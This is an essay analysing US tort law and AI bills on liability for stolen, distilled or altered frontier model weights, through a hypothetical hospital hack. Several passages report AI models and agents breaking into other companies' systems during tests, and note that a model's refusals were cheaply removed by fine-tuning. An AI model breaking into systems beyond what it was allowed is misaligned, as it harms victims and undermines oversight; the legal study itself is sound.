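A hospital that sued any of these four developers would have to show more than that the developer was to blame. American courts would decide the case under tort law, the rules on when people must compensate others for harm. Most tort law is state law that judges have developed case by case, so lawyers argue from earlier decisions on similar facts, and the outcome may differ between states.

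*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) lists twelve of the first tort suits about language models. In most of them, users or their families blame a chatbot for a mental breakdown or a death, and none is about stolen or extracted weights. A lawyer with a case about stolen weights would have to argue from decisions about anthrax, explosives, cars, fertiliser and personal data.

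### The four elements of negligence

The hospital would most likely sue for negligence. To win, it would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of reasonable care, that the developer breached that duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the hospital suffered damage, meaning a loss for which courts award compensation.

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that negligence fits stolen weights better than products liability, the special rules for defective goods. Those rules cover goods that a company sells or distributes, and a developer whose weights are stolen has not sold or distributed them. Negligence covers careless storage, as well as giving the weights to an outside tester without checking whether the tester's staff are trustworthy.

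### The duty to guard dangerous things

The closest precedent is a case about stolen anthrax. In autumn 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to people in Florida, New York and Washington. Robert Stevens, who worked at a company in Florida that received one, inhaled the anthrax and died. His widow sued the US government and Battelle, a private research institute. She alleged that the anthrax came from one of their laboratories, and that samples had been missing from the army's laboratory as early as 1992. The government replied that it owed no duty to a stranger and could not control an unknown criminal.

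In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Supreme Court of Florida held that a laboratory handling extremely dangerous material owes the public reasonable care to keep others from taking and spreading it. The defendants had chosen to work with the material, and potential victims had almost no way to protect themselves. The court also rejected the argument that poor security was only a failure to act. It quoted a textbook's example of a train driver's failure to blow the whistle, which courts treat as bad driving. On this reasoning, a developer that trains a dangerous model and guards it badly can't avoid responsibility by calling its poor security a failure to act.

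The ruling only allowed the widow's case to go ahead, and the government later settled. It also concerned a substance that ordinary people have no use for, so a court would more readily extend the ruling to a model that can attack a hospital's network by itself than to one that mostly writes letters. Ramakrishnan, who cites the anthrax case, says courts often find a duty when someone steals a dangerous thing and the harm is severe and highly foreseeable.

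In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), hackers had taken personal and financial details of about 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a Pittsburgh hospital group, and used some of the details to claim false tax refunds. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that UPMC owed its employees a duty to protect the data. UPMC had required them to hand it over, then stored it on internet-connected computers, allegedly without proper encryption or firewalls. The hackers' crime did not remove the duty, because it was the kind of crime that good security should have prevented.

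After *Dittman*, a developer could hardly argue that it owes nothing for weak computer security merely because the thief was a hacker. But UPMC's employees had entrusted UPMC with their data. A hospital that has never dealt with the developer has no such relationship with it, so the hospital would also have to rely on the anthrax case.

### Fertiliser and guns

Courts have been much less willing to hold companies liable for selling useful products to the public. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, sued the company they said had made the fertiliser in the bomb. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), the owner of the World Trade Center sued fertiliser makers over the 1993 bombing there. In both cases the plaintiffs argued that the makers could have used additives to make the fertiliser harder to detonate.

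Federal appeals courts rejected both suits before trial. They thought the makers could not reasonably have foreseen the attacks, since terrorists had rarely used fertiliser bombs in the United States. The bombers had also combined a harmless farm product with other ingredients, and the judges in *Gaines-Tabb* added that few people had the skill to do so.

These cases offer little defence to a developer whose weights are stolen, because nobody accused the fertiliser makers of failing to prevent theft. They are more useful to a developer that publishes its weights or sells access to its model, but the argument that misuse was unforeseeable is weaker than it was for fertiliser. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that AI companies themselves acknowledge that people could seriously misuse their models. The argument that misuse takes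 skill is also weaker if the model supplies that skill.

The American gun industry has an additional defence in a 2005 federal law, which bars most suits against gunmakers over crimes that others commit with their guns. The law makes an exception for gunmakers who knowingly violate the laws on gun sales. Mexico relied on that exception when it sued seven American gunmakers for supplying dealers who, it said, sold weapons to traffickers for Mexican drug cartels. It argued that the gunmakers had aided the dealers' illegal sales. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that an accomplice has to take part in the crime and want it to succeed, so a gunmaker doesn't aid dealers just by knowing that some of them break the law and doing too little about it.

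The court decided the case under a law about guns, so the ruling doesn't settle whether an AI developer can be negligent. It would help a developer if a victim accused the developer of aiding the attacker, because even a company that guards its weights carelessly doesn't want them stolen. The gun law also shows that Congress can shield an industry from tort suits.

### Breach: the Hand formula

A duty of reasonable care does not require every possible precaution. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard, Judge Learned Hand proposed a test for which precautions are reasonable. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

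$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm and $L$ its size. If the precaution only reduces the risk, $P$ is the size of the reduction.

Suppose better security would cost a developer $40 million a year and cut the yearly chance of theft from 2 to 0.5 per cent. A theft would do $5 billion of harm to other people on average, counting the thefts that lead to nothing. In millions of dollars, the comparison is

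$$40 < (0.02-0.005)\times 5{,}000 = 75$$

The security costs $40 million and avoids an expected loss of $75 million, so leaving it out is a breach. A second package that costs another $40 million and cuts the chance from 0.5 to 0.2 per cent would avoid an expected loss of only $15 million, so the developer may leave it out.

If the average harm from a theft were below about $2.7 billion, even the first package would cost more than it saved, and nobody can estimate that harm closely because there are so few examples of the crime. Juries seldom make such calculations anyway. Under California's standard instruction, they only have to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done in the defendant's situation.

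In practice, lawyers would argue about what other developers do. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts treat a failure to follow the industry's usual safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and give even more weight to the breach of a safety law. RAND's security levels and the companies' own security promises would therefore probably matter more than any estimate of $L$. A developer that publicly promised to protect its weights from criminal gangs, and then lost them to one, would have a weak defence.

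### Causation: whether better security would have helped

Besides proving that the developer was careless and that someone stole its weights, the hospital must show that it would not have suffered the loss if the developer had taken reasonable care.

In the example above, better security would have prevented three out of four thefts. If nothing is known about how the thief got in, it is more likely than not that it would have prevented this one, which meets the usual standard of proof. If a cheaper package, at $30 million, would have cut the chance of theft from 2 to 1.1 per cent, leaving it out would still be a breach, because it would have avoided an expected loss of $45 million. But it would have prevented only 45 per cent of thefts, so on those odds alone the hospital would lose.

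Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, sees this problem as a reason to abandon negligence liability for AI. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the standard for proving causation when the carelessness is clear. In the *Zuchowicz* case, Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. Under that rule, a hospital could get its case to a jury even with the 45 per cent figure.

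### When another person's crime ends liability

At least two crimes come between the developer's mistake and the hospital's loss, the theft and the attack. Either could be a superseding cause.

The strongest precedent for the hospital is *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), in which the D.C. Circuit held a truck's owner liable for an injury caused by someone who took the truck. The owner's driver had left it in a Washington alley with the key in the ignition, in breach of a local traffic rule. Within two hours an unknown person drove it away and ran someone over. Leaving the key was negligent because somebody might take the truck and drive it badly, so the fact that somebody did was no reason to excuse the owner. Under the same principle in the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law by judges, lawyers and academics, a crime does not end liability if its likelihood is what made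 the conduct negligent.

Most courts have nevertheless refused to make car owners pay. In *Roadway Express v. Piekenbrock* (1981), a thief had taken a Corvette with the keys in it and hit a lorry 21 minutes later. The Supreme Court of Iowa ruled for the owner and found that the "vast majority" of courts did the same where no law required drivers to remove the key. Some held that the owner had no duty to remove it. Others, including Iowa's, held that the theft was a superseding cause, since people may assume that others will obey the law. Owners still generally escape liability, according to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Owner Liability for Stolen Vehicle Chart* (2018), a law firm's survey of the states.

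Developers would find it harder to avoid liability for stolen weights than car owners do for stolen cars, for two reasons. First, courts sometimes hold car owners liable in "special circumstances" that make theft especially likely. In a Minnesota case that the Iowa court described, two drunk men stole a beer truck that its crew had left in a rough part of Minneapolis, with the key in it, while the crew had lunch. Frontier developers are in a similar position, since they know that criminals and foreign governments want their weights. Second, the harm is easier to foresee because it is closer to the thief's purpose. Most car thieves hope not to crash, but someone who steals a model known for its hacking ability may well want to use it for hacking.

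A developer is less likely to be held liable for harm that happens long after the theft or far from it. In *Williams v. Mickens* (1957), the Supreme Court of North Carolina worried that if an owner were liable for a thief's crash at the next crossing, there would be no reason to exclude crashes in the next town, county or state. Even the court that decided *Ross* did not hold the owner liable in *Casey v. Corson and Gruman Company*, where a truck stolen in Washington crashed many hours later, south of Petersburg in Virginia. A stolen weight file can be passed on hundreds of times and misused on another continent years later. A court might hold a developer liable for what the thief does in the first months but not for what a stranger does with the tenth copy.

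A law that required developers to secure their weights could change the outcome, as the traffic rule did in *Ross*. In a case about a car left with the key in it, the Supreme Court of California thought one could reasonably argue that a traffic rule like that one creates a duty to protect the public from thieves who drive badly.

### Damage: injuries and lost money

Suppose the attack on the hospital delays an operation and a patient dies. The family has suffered the kind of harm that negligence law compensates most readily. The hospital's claim is less certain, because it has lost income and paid for repairs, and courts compensate purely financial losses only in limited circumstances. In *Dittman*, the Pennsylvania judges allowed the employees to claim financial losses because UPMC's duty to protect their data didn't come from a contract. Other states may be stricter, and the hospital would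 have an easier case if the attacker had physically ruined its machines than if it had only lost business.

### The same elements for a distilled copy

Someone harmed by a distilled copy would have trouble proving the first three elements. The developer sold answers, probably harmless ones, to customers who then trained their own model, and it has not lost control of anything dangerous. Courts usually protect such ordinary sales. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check that their customers have driving licences. Makers of non-defective components are also generally not liable when another company uses those components in a defective machine, and the distiller's student model is even further removed from the developer's product than the machine is from its components.

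If a court found a duty, the victim would have to say what the developer should have done. The obvious answer is to close suspicious accounts sooner, but the burden $B$ would then include honest customers' loss of access when their accounts are closed by mistake. The victim would also have to show that the copied answers gave the student model the ability the attacker used, which is very hard from outside the company that trained it.

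The copier's decisions to train the student, leave out safeguards and release it could each count as a superseding cause. Since the disclosures of February 2026, no large developer can deny foreseeing distillation. But a developer could foresee that a rival would copy its model's programming skills without foreseeing an attack on a hospital. The hospital would have a much stronger claim against the company that trained and released the student, if it could bring that company before a court.

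### Strict liability for stored explosives

Under strict liability, the hospital would not need to prove a breach. In the best-known American example involving thieves, about 80,000 pounds (36 tonnes) of explosives blew up at a storage site outside Anchorage, Alaska, on 7 December 1973. Four young men had broken in and set a charge, apparently to hide an earlier theft. The explosion damaged buildings more than two miles away.

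In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court of Alaska held the companies that leased and ran the explosives store liable however careful they had been. It reasoned that they had created the danger for their own business, so they should bear the loss rather than uninvolved neighbours. The court also refused to treat the thieves' crime as a superseding cause. The companies knew of at least six earlier break-ins at their stores, and the crime led to an explosion on the site, which is the kind of harm that makes storing explosives dangerous.

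This precedent fits stolen weights imperfectly, because they are misused away from where they were stored. If the four men had carried the explosives off and blown up a bank a year later, the companies would have had a better argument against liability. Some states are also more lenient. New Mexico's jury instructions, in NMOneSource's *Explosives; ultrahazardous activities; absolute liability*, apply strict liability to the use of explosives but not to their storage.

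### Whether advanced AI is abnormally dangerous

For activities other than explosives, courts use a general test. The second Restatement, from 1977, has six factors:

- how likely the activity is to cause harm
- how serious the harm would be
- whether reasonable care can remove the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place where people carry it on
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

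The third Restatement reduces them to two conditions. The activity must create a highly significant and foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to dynamite and pet tigers. Someone who loses a hand to a neighbour's tiger can expect compensation, however strong the cage was. Weil argues elsewhere that training a frontier model is clearly uncommon, because it takes so much computing power, and that the real dispute would be about the size of the risk. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, reaches a similar view from a series of incidents in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke into other companies' systems during a test. Developers say their models are getting better at hacking and that safeguards are imperfect, so in Porcaro's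 view some risk remains whatever they do. Strict liability would also spare juries from deciding what careful AI research looks like.

Porcaro concedes that the rule has traditionally covered physical harm, while most hacking causes financial loss. Van der Merwe and colleagues also note that courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. Ramakrishnan expects more companies to build models with dangerous abilities, which will make the activity look more common. The third Restatement's wording is also a problem where someone misuses a model, because it covers activities that are dangerous even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and a thief is not taking reasonable care. Courts don't apply strict liability to gun sales for much the same reason.

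Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability could deprive people of AI's benefits. If a model taught programming so well that a beginner learned to break into databases, and its developer had to pay for every such crime, the developer would have good reason to make the model refuse questions that thousands of honest students ask. Weil would rather keep strict liability and have the government subsidise AI's benefits. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work, because a general subsidy leaves the developer with the same reason to refuse each risky question.

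This objection is weaker if strict liability applies only to stolen weights, because a developer can't prevent theft by making its model refuse students' questions. It could only guard the weights better or not build the most dangerous models, and the public might want it to do either.

Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether negligence law can deal with a risk nobody knows how to remove. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states. Weil thinks negligence is useless in such cases, because a court cannot name a reasonable precaution that the developer left out. Ramakrishnan replies that the decision to go ahead can itself be negligent, and cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows to be too dangerous for anyone to use. A jury could likewise find it unreasonable to train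 a model that no one could keep safe. Ramakrishnan is probably right about the law, but few juries would readily say that a widely used model should not exist.

### Why liability can discourage investigation

A developer that looks for risks creates evidence that can be used against it. If its tests show that a model can attack hospitals, and someone later obtains the weights and attacks one, the hospital's lawyers will use the tests to show that the developer knew of the danger. They may also ask for punitive damages, which are extra payments meant to punish reckless conduct. Ramakrishnan argues that this gives companies a reason not to investigate, and considers it especially worrying for AI because most of the people who understand the risks work for the developers.

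Strict liability would not solve the problem. Proof that the company knew would still lead to punitive damages, and evidence that a model caused harm would become more valuable to victims, since they would no longer have to prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan adds that a company that publishes its model's weights leaves victims with less evidence than one that runs the model itself and keeps records of its use. Liability can therefore favour publishing the weights, which is the riskier kind of release. This effect is stronger under strict liability, because under negligence the company would at least have to justify its choice to a jury.

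The same applies to security. In Alaska, the companies' knowledge of six earlier break-ins helped to defeat their defence. A developer that hires outsiders to attempt a theft will get a report on every weakness they found. That report will help the developer in court if the developer fixes the weaknesses, and hurt it otherwise. Companies therefore have the most reason not to look for the weaknesses that would cost the most to repair. They also have some reason to look, because a jury may well think that a careful company would have done so.

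Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could counter this by making developers pay extra damages if they failed to look for harm, failed to disclose it, or failed to employ independent investigators.

### Proving which model the attacker used

The hospital may not know that the attacker used AI, let alone whose. No provider keeps records of what a stolen copy does, so the hospital may be unable to connect the attack with one developer's weights unless the police seize the attacker's computer. Even with that proof, the developer can argue that an open-weight model would have served the attacker just as well.

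California's Supreme Court dealt with a similar gap in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women had been harmed before birth by DES, a drug their mothers took in pregnancy, but could not tell which company had made the pills. The court let them claim from each maker according to its share of the market. This would be hard to apply to AI models because the DES makers had all sold the same drug, while the possible sources of an attack include one company that guarded its weights badly and several that lawfully published theirs.

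### Harms too large to pay for

A company cannot pay more in damages than it has. Ramakrishnan gives an example of a developer worth $5 billion whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose among three levels of safety measures. If the catastrophe happens and the developer is liable, it loses its $5 billion and the victims bear the other $195 billion.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to others | Developer's expected payment |
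|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive measures, which cost $150 million more than the advanced ones and prevent another $800 million of expected harm. But under strict liability, a developer that cares only about money will choose the basic measures, because its total cost, including expected liability payments, is $60 million with those, $75 million with the advanced measures and $205 million with the comprehensive ones.

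Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a better incentive, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would accept the advanced measures as reasonable care, the developer will choose them over the basic ones, since it would pay $50 million and nothing more. But if only the comprehensive measures would satisfy the court, the developer will keep the basic ones and risk liability, because that costs $60 million rather than $200 million. On these figures, negligence works better than strict liability but still doesn't produce the safest result.

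Judges also sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms, Van der Merwe and colleagues report, because "enormous" liability seems unfair or bad for society. A developer that already expects to lose everything in court has little more to lose from a second disaster. Ramakrishnan worries that such a company might race to build a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Both articles conclude that governments need to set rules in advance for harms on this scale, because a lawsuit can begin only after the damage is done.

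## California's SB 1047 and the American bills that followed

In August 2024, California's legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), usually called SB 1047, which would have set safety rules for the most expensive AI models before any disaster happened. Developers would have had to guard their models' weights and report a theft within 72 hours. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. California and New York have since passed milder laws, and members of Congress drafted several federal bills in 2026.

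### What SB 1047 required

The bill mainly applied to "covered models", which took more than $10^{26}$ calculations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. Before starting to train one, a developer had to put reasonable protections in place against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. The protections had to suit the risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers such as foreign intelligence services. RAND had judged the same year that nobody could keep out the most capable states. But the bill required only reasonable protections, so a developer would not have broken the law merely because one of those states stole its weights.

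The bill also required the developer to be able to promptly shut down the model and all the copies and altered versions under the developer's control. This would have helped against an intruder running the model on the developer's own computers, but not against someone running a stolen file elsewhere, because the developer would not control that copy.

The bill required every developer to write a safety plan that included tests of what other people could do by modifying the model. The plan also had to consider whether someone could use the model to create another covered model in a dangerous way, which is the closest the bill came to addressing distillation.

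Under the bill, a developer could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or an altered version of it, would cause or "materially enable" a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from biological or chemical weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is a version of the marginal-risk argument. It also excluded harm unless the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model had materially contributed to it. Because this list includes storage, a developer that guarded its weights badly could be responsible for a resulting catastrophe even if it had never released the model.

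### When a copy becomes someone else's model

SB 1047 called most copies "covered model derivatives" and treated the original model's developer as their developer too. It treated anyone who trained a copy much further as the developer of a new model.

| What someone does with the model | Status of the result | Who counts as its developer |
|---|---|---|
| Copies it unchanged, or combines it with other software | Derivative | The original developer |
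| Trains it further, with up to $3\times10^{25}$ calculations | Derivative | The original developer |
| Trains it further, with more calculations than that and for more than $10 million | New covered model | Whoever trained it further |
| Trains a separate student model on its answers | Not a derivative, because it isn't a copy | The student's maker, if the student is large enough to be covered |

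Under SB 1047, someone who further trained a covered model became its developer only if they used at least 30 per cent of the computing power that made a new model covered. Qi and colleagues had removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than $0.20, so a thief could make a model far more dangerous without becoming its developer under the bill.

Read literally, the final text's definition of a derivative covers further training only if that training cost more than $10 million. A copy retrained for $600 would be neither a derivative nor a new covered model, so the bill's rules on derivatives would not cover the cheap alterations that worried people most. This was probably a drafting mistake. A court might have read the definition more sensibly, but a developer's lawyers would certainly have raised the point.

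### Who could sue, and for what

Only California's attorney general could sue a developer for breaking the safety rules. If a violation caused a death, an injury, damage to property or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30 per cent for later violations. A developer that had spent $200 million on computing power would have risked a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation and up to $60 million for a later one. The attorney general could also seek damages, punitive damages and court orders.

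The bill had no separate rule for harm done with a stolen or altered model, so a developer's liability would have depended on whether it had broken one of its own duties. A developer that had protected its weights reasonably would have owed nothing under SB 1047, whatever the thief did with them. If the developer had failed to protect them reasonably, the state could have sought a penalty even before anyone used the stolen copy, if the theft created an imminent threat. The damage would not have needed to reach $500 million, because the duty to secure the weights was not limited to critical harms.

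A hospital that lost money in an attack could not have sued under the bill, and the penalties would have gone to a state fund. But the bill left other laws in place, so the hospital could still have sued for negligence and pointed to the developer's violation as evidence.

The California Legislature also listed what courts should consider when judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Courts were to compare its safety plan with those of other developers with similarly powerful models, and to look at how rigorously it had investigated the risks. Ramakrishnan worries that liability discourages companies from looking for dangers. Under this list, a thorough investigation would have counted in the developer's favour, but it could also have shown that the developer knew about a weakness and had not fixed it.

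### The arguments for and against

State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Project Action and Encode Justice sponsored it. They argued that the largest developers had already promised governments to test their models for severe risks, and that a law should hold them to that promise. They did not want to wait for a catastrophe or for Congress, which they did not expect to act soon.

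Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected that the bill would punish developers for what other people did with their models, which no developer can fully predict. Wiener answered that developers only had to take reasonable care. He had changed the bill in August 2024 to make this clearer, since an earlier version required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The change addresses much of Li's objection, because developers would have had to look for catastrophic misuses and take sensible precautions, but not predict every misuse.

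Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's Brain research team, thought lawmakers should regulate harmful applications of AI and not the technology itself. An electric motor can drive a blender or a guided bomb, and nobody expects its maker to guarantee that it will never be used in a bomb. This is a good argument against holding developers responsible for everything their customers do, and courts reasoned similarly about fertiliser. It is a much weaker argument against requiring developers to secure their models' weights. Attacking a hospital is already illegal, and another law against it would not stop someone who had stolen a model. Only the developer can secure the weights, and doing so takes nothing away from honest users.

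SB 1047 gave developers of open-weight models more reason to worry, but the shutdown duty in its final text covered only copies that the developer controlled. The text therefore doesn't support the fear of Li and others that programmers would stop building on published models because the original developer had to keep a "kill switch" for them.

A company that publishes its model's weights can't stop strangers from retraining them. SB 1047 would have required the company to consider what the retrained versions might do, and would have barred it from publishing the model if there was an unreasonable risk that one of them would cause a critical harm. Supporters could fairly reply that this was the purpose of the bill. But the open-source side was right that nobody knew how to test for everything strangers might do to a model with techniques that didn't exist yet, and a cautious company might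 have kept a harmless model private.

Li also expected the bill to hurt universities and small companies. It would have directly affected few of them, since few could spend $100 million on a new model or $10 million on retraining one. It also proposed a public computing cluster for researchers, if the state could fund it. Indirect harm is more plausible, because academics would have fewer models to study if large companies became less willing to share weights. Stanford's Alpaca, for example, depended on Meta sharing LLaMA.

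### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because of which models it covered, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, such as whether it made important decisions or handled sensitive data.

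The legislature had made the bill more vulnerable to this criticism. An earlier version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, defined covered models by computing power but also included any that developers could reasonably expect to perform about as well as the largest ones. Dropping that clause gave developers a clearer rule but exempted cheaper models with the same abilities.

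On distillation, Newsom's objection looks stronger in hindsight, since a student model can acquire dangerous skills at a fraction of its teacher's training cost. But the objection is a poor reason to reject the bill's security rules. The models that cost the most to train are usually the ones most worth stealing, so training cost is a fairly good guide to how well a developer should guard a model. Newsom did not argue for lax security of model weights, and he agreed that California needed AI safety rules.

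### What survived in California and New York

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice. They recommended requiring companies to disclose more about their safety work and report serious incidents. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, largely followed that advice, and Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto. It took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased weights against theft, but lets them choose the precautions. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, for instance if a company doesn't follow its own plan, but the law doesn't give people harmed by a stolen model a new right to sue.

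SB 53 also has a narrow rule on reporting theft. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" (exfiltration means copying data out of a system), but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". A developer whose model weights are stolen therefore doesn't have to report the theft under that clause until someone is hurt or killed as a result. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of a theft that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

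New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began closer to SB 1047. The version legislators passed in June 2025 had a very similar list of incidents, including the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use" of a model's weights, and the same 72-hour reporting deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The act kept the 72-hour deadline, whereas California normally allows 15 days.

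In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the two states' transparency rules and those of a similar Illinois law substantially identical. Bullock also shows that a company can comply while disclosing little. Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones plan in general terms, and California has no realistic way to make it publish more. Still, a specific promise in such a plan could help a victim who sues for negligence, which gives companies a reason to keep their plans vague.

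### The White House and other people's crimes

On 20 March 2026, the White House published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a set of recommendations to Congress. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* (Tran, 2026) quotes its advice against letting states penalize developers for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". States could still enforce their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, but would leave the regulation of AI development to the federal government. The recommendations would become law only if Congress passed legislation.

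Tran finds it hard to separate a developer's own failures from other people's conduct. Tran's examples are chatbots, but the same difficulty arises with weights. Suppose a state requires developers to take reasonable care of their weights, and fines one whose weights were stolen and sold to someone who used them to attack a hospital. The state and the developer would disagree about whether the fine punished the developer for its own poor security or for someone else's crime.

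Tran expects states to respond by writing narrower rules that are easier to defend. For example, a state might require developers to encrypt their weights, because a developer who fails to do so breaks the rule even if no one steals them. A general duty of reasonable care would be harder to defend, but unlike an encryption rule, it can adapt to new kinds of attack.

By autumn, members of the administration were speaking much more favorably of liability. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. On 9 October, a new White House task force told developers to disclose incidents "immediately" or face unspecified consequences.

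This is hard to reconcile with the March framework. Most of the existing law is state law, and it can't do much to keep developers careful if Congress stops states from applying it whenever a third party commits the crime. The two positions are easier to reconcile if officials were thinking mainly of AI agents that break into computers on their own, as several had during tests that summer, because there may then be no human criminal to blame. Ben Hayum, a researcher at CNAS, told Eastland it was still unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for making sure their models don't contribute to harm.

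### A federal duty to report theft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would set national rules for the largest developers and suspend some state laws for three years. Developers would have to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. According to Bullock's summary, these incidents include the theft of a frontier model's weights. Independent auditors would regularly check whether the developers' precautions were adequate.

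Those audits could improve on the state laws, because someone other than the developer would examine the developer's security. But Bullock points out that while the government could penalise a developer for refusing to hire an auditor or hand over records, the draft doesn't clearly require the developer to fix what the auditor finds. A company that learned an insider could easily copy its weights might file the report and do nothing more.

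The draft would suspend state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock calls it the best federal framework so far but opposes it as written, expecting courts to read that phrase broadly enough to cover more than the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft would not stop the hospital from suing. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists common-law claims, including product liability, among those the draft would preserve. In this respect, Trahan and Obernolte's draft differs from the White House framework, which would limit liability for third parties' crimes.

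By July, nobody had formally introduced the discussion draft. Many observers doubted it would get through committee, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026).

### Who answers for an altered model

In 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in the US Senate. It would let individuals and federal and state attorneys general sue developers over AI systems, much as people sue the makers of defective goods. A developer would be strictly liable for harm caused by a defective and unreasonably dangerous system, but not for harm "solely caused by a substantial modification".

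A substantial change must be deliberate, must alter the system's purpose, function or design, and must be one that the developer neither authorised nor could reasonably have anticipated when the system left its control. A user who makes such a change, or who causes the harm by intentionally misusing the system, becomes liable as a developer.

This exception would protect a developer less than it first seems to. After years of published research on removing refusals, a developer can reasonably anticipate that someone who copies its model will try it, so the removal might not count as a substantial modification. Even if it did, the original model may have supplied the hacking ability, and then the change wouldn't be the sole cause of the harm. The exception also applies only to strict liability, so a victim could still claim that the developer designed the model carelessly.

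The *AI LEAD Act* deals poorly with theft, though. Its strict liability rule applies to systems that were defective "at the time of sale or distribution", and a developer that keeps its weights private has not sold or distributed them. Its negligence rules cover design and warnings but don't mention storage, so a well-designed model on a badly guarded server could fall outside the act. The hospital would then have to rely on ordinary state negligence law, which the act would leave in place wherever the two don't conflict.

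The bill could be more useful against the maker of a distilled copy. It would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before offering a system there. That would remove one obstacle to suing a Chinese company over a model it had trained on Claude's answers, but collecting damages would still be difficult if the company had no assets in the United States.

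Other bills also make a developer's responsibility depend on how much someone else has changed the model. A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would treat a company that substantially modifies an AI system as its developer, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI laws, proposed a model bill that treats the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party alters the AI model both substantially and unforeseeably.

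A companion bill by the Future of Life Institute (2026) went further for open-weight models. It would make a developer that publishes weights strictly liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from them, including harm from altered versions. A time limit makes some sense because a published model's marginal risk usually falls as newer models appear, but five years is very long by that measure.

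### Hacking, strict liability and a duty of care

Hawley returned to the subject in autumn 2026, this time with Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes their plan to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies and users who deploy an AI agent to commit crimes. At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley gave the example of an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room. Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the senators had introduced the bill by the evening of 1 October.

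Recklessness usually means ignoring a known serious risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a somewhat lower bar, under which developers would be liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. On either description, the bill is about how companies design and use their models. Someone who deliberately attacks a hospital with a stolen model would be an obvious target for the criminal penalties. The bill would be harder to use against a developer whose only mistake was poor security.

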